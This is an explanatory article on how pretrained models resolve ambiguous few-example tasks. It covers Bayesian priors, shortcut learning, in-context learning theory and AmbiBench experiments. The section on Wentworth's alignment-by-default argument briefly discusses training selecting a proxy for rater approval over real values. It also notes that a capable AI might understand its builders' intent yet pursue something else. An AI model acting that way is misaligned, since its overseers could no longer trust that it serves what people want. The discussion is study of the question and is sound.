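# Pretrained representations as a prior over human intentions in few-example task learning

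## What do a few examples leave unsaid?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, which it usually learns from examples that a person has labelled. Suppose a person shows it some red squares labelled A and some blue circles labelled B, then gives it a blue square. The right answer is A if the person meant to sort by shape and B if they meant to sort by colour, but the examples fit both rules. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* to introduce a very general problem in machine learning. A few examples rarely specify a task completely, so the learner has to rely on its own assumptions for the rest. One hopeful view is that AI models trained on very large amounts of human writing and pictures already assume roughly what a person would, so a few examples or a short instruction can convey much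 of what the person intends.

Researchers call this situation *task ambiguity*. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) defines it as more than one task fitting all the instructions and examples the user has supplied, and distinguishes it from ambiguous input. A program that has to work out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" has a clear task, but the sentence doesn't give enough information to complete it. In the blue square example, the object is fully visible, but it is unclear what the program should do.

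If the person meant shape, then colour is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. The rule "red is A, blue is B" is then a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a spurious feature, succeeds on the training data and fails elsewhere. If the person meant colour, shape would be the spurious feature and sorting by shape would be the shortcut. The blue square is a *disambiguating example* because the candidate tasks label it differently, so its correct label shows which task the person meant. A red circle would also distinguish the two tasks.

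Real networks do learn unintended rules that fit their training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, and it did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the category. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict the diagnosis from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

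A general preference for shape would not fix this. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that an object recogniser should use shape and ignore background texture, but that the opposite choice is sensible for traffic signs or some medical images. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help much either. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets leave many opportunities for shortcuts, and they conclude that data cannot replace assumptions. The right example does help. In a case from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, and labelling a single cow in the desert is enough to distinguish "sort by animal" from "sort by background".

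Nelson Goodman illustrated a version of this difficulty with the word "grue", which he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, disputes Goodman's stronger conclusion that no account of induction can choose between these two ways of continuing the pattern, but grants that past patterns can continue in many ways.

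Ordinary text examples can be ambiguous too. The pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" (the Hwasong-6 is a missile) fits both "name the producer" and "name the country", while "Gmail: Google" fits only the producer task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's internal signals on prompts with each kind of pair. The ambiguous pairs weakened the signals for the producer task and triggered those for the country task. A pair like "cut: cut" is even worse, because it could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) deliberately includes this kind of ambiguity in its test tasks.

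### Putting odds on two readings

Probability theory gives a tidy way to keep track of what the examples contribute and what the learner brought along. The *prior* is how plausible the learner finds each possible task before it sees the examples. The *likelihood* of a task is how probable the examples would be if that task were the intended one. The *posterior* is how plausible the learner finds each task after it has seen them. For two rival tasks, Bayes' rule connects the three in odds form, with $D$ for the examples:

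$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid D)}{P(\text{colour}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{shape})}{P(D\mid\text{colour})}$$

The posterior odds of two hypotheses are their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as the degree to which one hypothesis predicts the data better than the other.

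Suppose the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the shape rule over the colour rule, a prior of 90%, and that people mislabel 5% of examples by accident whichever rule they have in mind. The label A for a red square then has probability 0.95 under both rules, as does the label B for a blue circle, so each example has a likelihood ratio of 1. Likelihood ratios multiply for independent observations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, so even a million of these examples would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

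Suppose we add one blue square labelled A. That label has probability 0.95 under shape and 0.05 under colour, so the odds in favour of shape are multiplied by 19. They rise from 9:1 to 171:1, which is a probability of about 99.4%. If the label were B instead, the odds would fall to 9:19, or roughly 2:1 in favour of colour.

The factor of 19 comes entirely from the noise level. With 20% of labels wrong it would be 4, and if the labels were coin tosses it would be 1. The prior matters in a different way. A learner that starts at 999 to 1 *against* shape needs three blue squares labelled A before it leans towards shape at all, and one that gives shape a probability of exactly zero never gets there. Three labels may sound cheap. But somebody has to realise that blue squares are the thing to label, and a user who never thought about colour probably won't. (A learner could also ask, which is what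 Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues had their models do.)

More context usually reduces ambiguity, though any one addition can increase it. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, on average, adding to a prompt lowers task ambiguity or leaves it unchanged. The blue square illustrates why the average matters. A simple measure of ambiguity is the probability of the less likely task, which is 10% before the blue square. The learner expects the label A with probability 86%, and that label lowers the ambiguity to 0.6%. The label B raises it to 32%. Weighted by the learner's expectations, the average is 5%, half the original figure. Because the average depends on those expectations, the result doesn't cover the examples users actually send if the learner's prior badly misjudges those users.

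Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) observed in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that even with the best possible prior, a small dataset may contain too little information to determine the task. If nine users in ten mean shape, and no one sends a blue square to distinguish shape from color, a learner that always goes by shape gets the tenth user wrong even though it made the best guess available.

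The arithmetic assumes that the way someone picked the examples had nothing to do with the rule, but people don't usually pick examples like that. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum told eight people that a hidden rule accepted certain numbers under 100, showed them a few of those numbers, and asked how likely the rule was to accept others. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly settled on multiples of ten, although multiples of five and even numbers fit as well. Tenenbaum explains this by treating the examples as random draws from the numbers the rule accepts. Between 1 and 100 there are ten multiples of ten and twenty multiples of five, so each example is twice as probable under the narrower rule, and four examples favour it by a factor of 16 before any prior is applied. A Bayesian model built this way accounted for about 91% of the variation in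 people's ratings.

Under that way of sampling, the red squares can carry information after all. If squares come in five equally common colours and red things in only two equally common shapes, someone who meant "squares" would draw a red one a fifth of the time, while someone who meant "red things" would draw a square half the time. Two red squares then lower the odds in favour of "squares" from 9 to 1 to 1.44 to 1, because the absence of other colours is evidence for "red things". With only two colours and two shapes, equally common, both probabilities are one half, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

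### Giving a pretrained model its task

A neural network's prior is implicit in its design and training rather than stated as odds like "9 to 1", so one often has to infer it from the network's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut in the stars and moons example, because its design handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Bayes' rule describes what an ideal learner would do with its assumptions, but we have to measure how closely a given network matches that ideal.

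*Pretraining* adds many more assumptions. It means training a model on a large, general body of data, usually human text or images, before anyone gives it a particular task. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes pretraining a language model as adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, using a collection in which web pages typically make up a large share. Predicting what people write may require some grasp of what they mean, so the resulting prior might be a good one.

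A user can give a pretrained model a task by instruction alone, by examples in the prompt, or by further training. Instructions, like examples, leave gaps. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, mentions a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves the table's format and contents open. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack critical information. A model with a good prior can pick the most likely kind of table, but the prior helps much less when the user has forgotten to say which customer's invoice to pay.

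In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with as many as would fit, so it had most of what it needed before the first example. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge from pretraining. Brown and colleagues were more careful and left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one it has met. The argument about priors relies on recognition, since a prior can only favour tasks the model can already represent.

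*Fine-tuning* continues training a pretrained model's weights on data for a particular task. In 2020 it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset is more able to rely on spurious features, which is the red-square problem at a larger scale.

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning a model on instructions and human-approved responses to make it better at following instructions in general. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), models with this training seem to need fewer examples than their predecessors. The training also complicates the evidence, because an experiment on the tuned model can't by itself separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

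The claim under examination is that models pretrained on human text and images already represent what people are likely to mean. If so, their prior would give the intended task a high probability, and a short instruction or a few disambiguating examples would be enough to identify it. But the prior may favour something people did not mean. The examples then have to outweigh it, and people may not think to supply the right ones. The prior may also favour a human error, because a model that learns from what people write and do also learns their mistakes.

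An experiment in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) comes close to the case of a prior that favours the wrong thing. Models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without examples, the longer the models reasoned, the less they relied on hours of study, the feature that mattered, and the more they relied on sleep, activity and stress. Including 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades in the prompt largely corrected this. It is debatable which kind of failure this was, since many people would also expect sleep and stress to affect grades.

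The human-error case is harder for a user to catch. Chan and colleagues point out that pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text, which may not be correct, and that even careful textbooks include wrong answers to show students common mistakes. A model with pretraining alone may therefore answer a question incorrectly and then explain why the answer is wrong. A user can at least see that error, because the explanation identifies it. Brown and colleagues expected a model given only an instruction to avoid spurious correlations, except those that occur very broadly across the pretraining data. A user who shares the misconception behind such a correlation has no reason to provide an example that would expose it.

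## Why might pretraining supply a prior that favours what people mean?

The case for expecting a helpful prior from pretraining has three steps.

1. People write to get something done, such as explaining, selling or complaining. What a writer is after affects which words come next, so a model that predicts those words does better if it keeps track of the writer's goal.
2. A model that has learned to predict a great deal of text therefore represents the tasks people commonly set, such as translating a sentence or separating praise from complaints, and it gives common tasks more weight than odd ones.
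3. A user's examples don't have to teach the task. They only have to pick it out from the tasks the model already represents, which takes far less information.

Jacob Andreas argued for the step about goals in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A language model sees only text and never the beliefs or aims of the person who wrote it. Andreas argued that it can still infer what sort of person probably wrote a passage, and that this inference shapes the continuation much as a writer's intentions shape real writing. Suppose a message begins "I have now called your helpline four times". The rest probably demands something and probably isn't a joke. A model could get there by linking phrases to other phrases, but representing "an annoyed customer who wants a refund" covers thousands of such messages at once. (The persona selection model extends this idea from goals to whole characters.)

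Some evidence suggests that models pick up tasks this way. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) traces the view of pretraining as learning many tasks at once to OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. It cites a test of 57 text-understanding tasks on which the largest GPT-3 beat chance by almost 13 percentage points on average without any examples. That score is poor by today's standards, but nobody had trained the model on those tasks.

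The claim about weight is the weakest part of this argument. Pretraining teaches a model how documents continue, and the tasks that are common in documents may differ from the ones users have in mind. For example, a line like "Translate 'cheese' into French" might well come from a worksheet. A model with a perfect prior over worksheets would then continue with another question instead of the translation. Instruction tuning is partly meant to correct this mismatch.

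### Examples as clues to a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, formalised the idea of picking out a known task. In their account, every document begins with a hidden *concept* that governs how the text moves from one thing to the next. A short biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict later sentences, the model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

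A prompt with examples makes use of the same ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. For a list of possible concepts, the calculation is

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{concept, prompt})\;P(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the posterior. An ideal predictor predicts what would come next under each concept, weights each prediction by how plausible that concept is given the examples, and adds up the results. Once a single concept has nearly all the weight, the predictor behaves as if it had been given the task.

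The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. After "Albert Einstein was German", a real biography would continue with "physicist" and not with "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps between examples are improbable under every concept, including the right one, and they could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues therefore require the concepts to be *distinguishable*. For the concept $\theta^*$ that the examples share and every rival $\theta$, they need

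$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in each example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how far the two concepts disagree, on average, about token $j$. The terms on the right bound the confusion that the start of each example and the separators between examples can cause. Each example must therefore provide more evidence for the right concept than these unnatural joins can provide against it. If it does, the influence of the other concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and with enough examples the model's predictions become as good as possible. Longer examples help because every token, including those in the inputs, can add evidence.

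Xie and colleagues prove that if two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the extra error is limited and falls as examples get longer, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also produce similar outputs. But they assume that the test item comes from the same source as the examples. The result therefore doesn't help the person with the red squares and blue circles, because the blue square that comes next is unlike anything in the prompt.

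To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained Transformers (the design behind GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older design) on it. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number of examples (up to 64) and with their length. Extra examples made no difference when a Transformer was pretrained on documents from only one concept, or on random text that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the documents needed hidden concepts for the model to infer, not just variety.

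In-context learning also failed on five concepts that were absent from pretraining. This supports the view that the model was recognising tasks, but it also means that in-context learning would have failed for a user with a truly new task.

Some of the GINC results fit ideal inference less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but order would not matter to a learner that treated them as an unordered set. Larger Transformers also learned better in context even when they predicted the pretraining text equally well. In one setting, models with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text but scored 81% and 85%. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the pretraining data and does not explain that gap.

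Xie and colleagues' guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many examples, but the theory is meant to explain learning from a few. Wies and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of one over the smallest prior of any task, so making a task a thousand times rarer adds to that number instead of multiplying it by a thousand. Their result still holds if the labels are flipped at random, because the inputs alone can show which task is intended. A list of film reviews suggests sentiment analysis whatever labels follow, and they cite experiments in which random labels barely reduced performance.

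That helps distinguish translation from sentiment analysis, but not a shape rule from a colour rule, where the inputs are the same and only the labels can show which task is meant. The guarantee can't cover the second case because it requires any two tasks to differ by more information than one token can carry, and two rules that disagree only about a one-token label never differ by that much.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate what pretraining can fix from what it can't. They study regression, where the model predicts a number, and split its expected error into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the distance between the model and an ideal predictor that knows the mix of tasks in pretraining. More pretraining shrinks it. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, because the prompt hasn't settled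 which task the user means, and only more context can reduce it. They show that the error from not knowing the type of task is at most

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2}+(T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the right type, $T$ is the number of types, $k$ is now the number of examples, and $B$ limits the size of the outputs. $D$ is the average information per example against the closest wrong type, and $C$ is a second rate of the same kind. The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the prior odds against the right type. A bad prior therefore makes the initial error bound larger, and the examples wear it down exponentially.

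They do so only if $D$ is above zero. The theorem assumes this, but a stream of red squares and blue circles would violate it. Where the assumption held, experiments supported the theory. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems, and after a few examples it predicted almost as well as an ideal predictor given the problem type in advance.

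### How many examples a good prior saves

With 5% label noise, each correctly labelled disambiguating example multiplies the odds of the intended task by 19, so the effect of a prior is easy to calculate. The table gives the probability of the intended task after a run of such examples.

| Prior of the intended task | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
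| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 12% |

To be at least 95% sure, a learner that starts at even odds needs one example, a learner that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs four, and a learner that starts at one in a million needs six. In general, the number is

$$n=\frac{\log(\text{odds wanted})+\log(\text{prior odds against})}{\log 19}$$

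rounded up. Each factor of 19 in the prior is worth one example.

If the user supplies clean disambiguating examples, a learner with an excellent prior (even odds) needs only three fewer examples than one with a prior of 1 in 1,000. The prior helps more when the examples are worse. If 20% of labels are expected to be wrong, the learner needs three examples from even odds and eight from 1 in 1,000, even if every label the user gives happens to be correct. If only one in twenty of the examples a user would naturally send is disambiguating, and noise is again 5%, the user has to send about 20 examples on average from even odds and 80 from 1 in 1,000.

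The table also assumes that each example counts against every rival task. That is fair when there is one strong rival, such as colour against shape. Suppose instead that the remaining probability is spread over many tasks, each of which labels a new item A or B as if by coin toss. A correct label then rules out only about half of them and multiplies the odds of the intended task by roughly 1.9. Reaching 95% takes about five examples from even odds and about sixteen from 1 in 1,000. A good prior therefore saves the most examples when there are many things a user could have meant.

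By the same calculation, a user needs more examples when the model's default is wrong. If the model puts 99.9% probability on colour and the user means shape, shape starts at 1 in 1,000, and the user needs three extra examples, the same number that someone with the usual meaning saves. A labelling mistake cancels one correct example, which raises the number of extra examples to four.

### Do language models update like this?

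According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), a model with unlimited capacity and pretraining data could minimise its prediction error across many tasks only by giving the Bayesian prediction. Real models have limits on both, but the theory gives a reason to expect something close to Bayesian behaviour. The paper also mentions another explanation of in-context learning, in which a Transformer carries out something like gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training) on the examples as it reads them. A model that worked purely by fitting the examples would rely less on its knowledge of what people usually want.

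Training may affect which of these a network does. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes earlier work on linear regression in which the method a network effectively used on its examples changed with the diversity of its pretraining tasks. Wies and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that large models can use the prompt to learn tasks that weren't in pretraining. GINC's small networks could not do this. Recognition alone is therefore too simple an account of large models.

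Language models also don't perform exact Bayesian inference. If a Bayesian samples further data from their own predictions and updates on it, their beliefs should, on average, stay the same. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts experiments from 2024 in which language models violated this rule on several simple tasks, and the experimenters concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The order of the examples also affects the models' predictions, though it should make no difference when the examples are just a set.

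Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept both findings and measure how much these violations worsen predictions. They gave two versions of the Qwen2.5 model 256 random coin flips and scored the prediction for the next one, after a small adjustment that kept every probability above zero. The smaller model did worse than the ideal Bayesian predictor by 0.020 bits and the larger by 0.011, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple counting, especially when data were scarce. Counting gives zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, whereas the models gave it some. A predictor with a prior behaves this way, although predicting coin flips is very different from inferring what somebody wants.

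Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often started with a skewed expectation of how a coin would behave, and that flips in the prompt influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. As they saw flips, the models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from the bad starting point. If the same holds for tasks, the updating in the table above is roughly right and the main concern is the number in its first column.

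Models do much worse when they have to report their beliefs about a list of hypotheses. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and gave models the prior, the full statistical description of eight protein classes and the results of up to six experiments. When models had to answer without reasoning first, their stated beliefs were far from the correct posterior, and relying on those beliefs lowered the final success rate by at least 30% relative to an ideal Bayesian. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, until the researchers gave it a Python environment to run them in.

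Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold or another, and checked whether the answers could belong to a single consistent set of beliefs. When each question came in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios failed for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions together reduced the failure rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore a simplification to speak of "the prior" as one fixed table of odds, at least for the beliefs a model states, because the prior depends partly on the surrounding prompt.

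Researchers can also build that dependence in deliberately. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that networks trained purely to learn in context usually have their prior fixed in their weights, where a user can't adjust it. They trained a small network to read 20 related datasets before the target dataset and to take its prior from those. On linear regression problems like those in its training, it closely matched a statistical method that was given the correct form of the problem. They trained the network specifically to do this, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot will take its prior from a user's earlier requests.

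### Alignment by default

The most ambitious use of the argument concerns human values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asked whether ordinary progress in machine learning might, without any special effort, produce *aligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues what people actually value.

Wentworth begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything those people do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But nobody could use it to build a machine that serves those values without knowing which features of the molecules correspond to them. A model that predicts people well therefore learns their values in the sense of containing them, and the hard part is pointing to them within the model.

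Real networks may make the pointing easier, because they lack the capacity to track molecules and so have to compress. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees, although nobody taught the networks about trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. Many different systems that learn to predict the world should arrive at the same summaries. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that human values have a similarly simple representation in networks trained for prediction.

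In the discussion below the post, Wentworth proposed quickly testing whether a concept is a natural abstraction by asking whether people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition. Human values seemed to pass easily, but evolutionary fitness was less clear, since people tend to get it wrong until they see the definition. The test ties the argument directly to learning from few examples, but it only shows that people share a concept, and the question is whether a network shares it too. Another participant noted that people can also feel they have grasped something that can't exist, such as a voting system that meets every condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem.

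The next stage is training on data about what people want. These data are only a *proxy* for real values, because they record what people approved or clicked on. Wentworth hoped that the network would already have a simple representation of values and use it as a shortcut for predicting the proxy. For this to happen, the data must be good enough to show that human values are relevant, but too noisy for the network to work out how people produced the labels. Wentworth conceded that data meeting both conditions may not exist, and put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20% even if the network has the representation. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with the overall estimate of about 10%.

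Probably the most damaging objection came from a commenter on the post. A model that predicts people well will contain a concept of human values, but also concepts of what people *say* about values, one for each of many groups. If the training data consist of things people say, one of those concepts will fit the data better than the values themselves, and having many of them makes a good fit more likely. Wentworth basically agreed, and replied that this was why the approach would probably fail and was the source of the 10–20% figure.

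A few labels can overturn a strong prior if a proxy fits them better. Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of "what is good for people" over "what the raters approve", the two differ on one answer in twenty, and labels match the raters' approval 95% of the time. Each answer on which they differ then favours approval by a factor of 19, and after three of them approval has a probability of 87%. On average, 60 labels include three such answers. A prompt with ten examples will often contain none, while a training set of thousands contains hundreds. A good prior is therefore safest with little data, and collecting more of the same flawed data makes matters worse. Real training may not follow this calculation, since a network could settle on the simple representation early and then face little pressure to change, which is roughly what Wentworth hoped for.

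One proposed solution was to find the model's concepts of what people say and temporarily remove them, so that training has to rely on the concept of what they mean. The person who suggested it didn't expect it to work. Another reader hoped that the pretrained model would lack proxies specific to a training setup, but pointed out that people write a great deal about how they train AI, so a good predictor probably represents those proxies too.

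Later reviews of the post disagreed about which concept the examples were supposed to pick out. One reviewer accepted the general mechanism, giving the example of a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points at two power outlets in turn. You assume they mean "power outlets", not "places to keep a screwdriver away from". But the reviewer doubted that "human values" works like this. In the reviewer's view, nobody could recognise from ten examples the ideal that a perfect philosopher would reach after long reflection, and the everyday use of the phrase is full of contradictions. An AI that maximised the everyday version might produce a lot of showy virtue and not much good. The reviewer thought 10% was much too high.

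Wentworth replied that nearly everyone had missed the distinction between human values and their *inputs*, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth thought the inputs were very likely natural abstractions, but was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. This doubt matters less for everyday requests than for alignment. For example, sorting someone's photographs by animal requires the model to share their concept of a cow, but not their values.

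A second reviewer restated the thesis so that it applies to any task. The learner needs fewer labels if the rule behind them is simple to describe in terms of what the model has already learned from unlabelled data. It always needs some labels, though, and something still has to connect them to what people want.

### Represented, likely, selected

The statement "the model already knows what people mean" combines the claims that the model represents the intended concept, that the concept has a high prior weight, and that the user's examples select it. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

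Finding a tree neuron is evidence only that a network represents trees. A network can represent a concept and still give it a very low prior. One of the reviewers of *Alignment By Default* gives the example "head or thumb but not any other body part", which anyone can understand but nobody would think of on seeing a picture of a head. Grue is the same sort of concept. GINC's new concepts failed because pretraining had given the networks no representation of them, so the examples could not select them. The objection about what people say about values concerns selection. Someone who raises it can accept that the model represents real values and gives them a high prior, and still expect the labels to select something else.

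None of the three claims covers what a system does with a concept once it has one. Several of Wentworth's readers stressed that a capable AI could understand what its builders intended and still pursue something different. This matters a great deal for a system that acts on its own, but hardly at all for a classifier that sorts squares, since all it does is apply the rule.

The three claims also call for different tests. One can test whether a model represents a task by describing the task in full and seeing whether the model can do it. Experiments with ambiguous prompts test which of two tasks has more prior weight by giving examples that fit both and seeing which the model follows. One can then test selection by adding disambiguating examples one at a time and counting how many it takes to change the model's answer. In principle, that count also gives an estimate of the prior, but the estimate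 depends on how much label noise the model assumes. An ideal learner that assumes 5% of labels are wrong and switches after exactly three examples must have started with odds between 361 and 6,859 to 1 against the intended task. If it assumes 20% are wrong, the same three examples imply odds of only 16 to 64 to 1. A model that is slow to switch may therefore have a strong prior, or it may just give each label little weight.

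## Do language models pick the intended task when the examples fit two?

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin and colleagues gave people and language models the same ambiguous examples and compared their choices. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six tasks in which the learner labels sentences X or Y. Every sentence has two features that could decide its label, so the tasks come in pairs.

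| The label depends on | or on | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| human or animal subject | indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon. |
| religious or secular leader | "he" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| proper or common noun | negation or no negation | Christopher Nolan was not in the museum. |

Each prompt in the first experiment gave two labelled sentences and a third to label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" might be labelled X and "The director is in the museum" labelled Y, so the label could depend on the subject or the location. "The hiker is in the meadow" would then be Y if the subject matters, because a hiker is human like the director, and X if the location matters, because a meadow is outdoors like the canyon. Each model answered 720 prompts with an informative instruction, which named the feature that mattered, and 720 with an uninformative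 one, which replaced the feature's name with "category withheld". The 84 human participants saw one prompt each.

When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's largest models with instruction tuning based on human feedback, came close. The other models did fairly badly, including plain models with 175 and 178 billion parameters and OpenAI's smaller models with human-feedback training. In 2022, reliably following even a one-line instruction required both large scale and human-feedback training.

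When the category's name was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected, since nothing in the prompt showed which feature mattered. But when the intended feature was negation, people scored 100% without being told. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people but not to models. The 100% figure is rough, because if the prompts were evenly divided, only about eight people saw that version. Without the category's name, a prompt about negation looks just like one about proper nouns, so anyone who always goes by negation gets the proper-noun prompts wrong.

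AmbiBench chooses the intended feature at random, so a learner gains nothing on average by preferring one feature to another. The benchmark is therefore a good measure of how well a model selects the intended feature from the prompt, but a poor measure of whether the model's prior matches what people usually mean.

In the second experiment, which tested selection directly, models and people labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each one. Since the two features vary independently, the chance that $n$ labelled sentences still fit both is $1/2^{\,n-1}$, which is 1 in 16 after five sentences and below 1% after eight. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models and people with a *Bayesian oracle*, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and makes no mistakes afterwards.

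All the models and the 96 people scored well below the oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly beat the people, who did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters) and OpenAI's much smaller Curie (6.7 billion). Size alone again didn't help, as Curie reliably beat the plain Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. Human-feedback training made Curie worse and Davinci much better. By the end, even the smallest model always answered X or Y, so the weak models had learned the answer format but not which feature the letters stood for.

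The comparison with people needs some care. Participants had to type 20 answers about hawks and rabbis for a modest fee, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that fatigue or distraction may have lowered their scores. (Several did say they enjoyed it.)

Models could also choose the right task without being able to name it. After showing the two best models 20 labelled sentences, the researchers asked them what the withheld category was. The models sometimes got religious leaders and proper nouns right but struggled with the other categories, for example answering "animals" when the feature was an outdoor location. If a user asks a model of that generation what task it has inferred, the answer may therefore be wrong even when the model has inferred the right task.

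### Where the skill came from

Human-feedback training helped with the 20 sentences, which is odd because it was meant to make models follow instructions, and the instruction here was useless. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of OpenAI's training prompts had combined a vague instruction with examples, so the model had to work out the instruction's meaning from the examples. OpenAI hadn't released the data, so the researchers tested the idea on plain Davinci.

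Davinci was fine-tuned on 272 prompts, each containing 4 to 20 labelled sentences, from four of the six tasks and tested on the other two. This was repeated three times in total, with a different pair held out each time. In all three cases Davinci caught up with text-davinci-002, and over the first eight sentences it did better. Control models trained on the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying in each prompt so that there was never any ambiguity to resolve, didn't improve at all.

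The held-out features never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and 272 prompts about animals and rabbis can't teach a network what negation is, so davinci must have already represented negation from pretraining. But it didn't regularly compare the candidate features and keep the one that tracked the labels until it was fine-tuned on a small number of suitable prompts. This supports the idea that pretraining provides the concepts, but counts against the stronger idea that pretraining alone makes a model use a user's examples well.

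It is less clear how far this behavior generalizes, because the training and test prompts all had the same format, with exactly two candidate features, and a model could learn to rely on that. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that real requests can have any number of interpretations.

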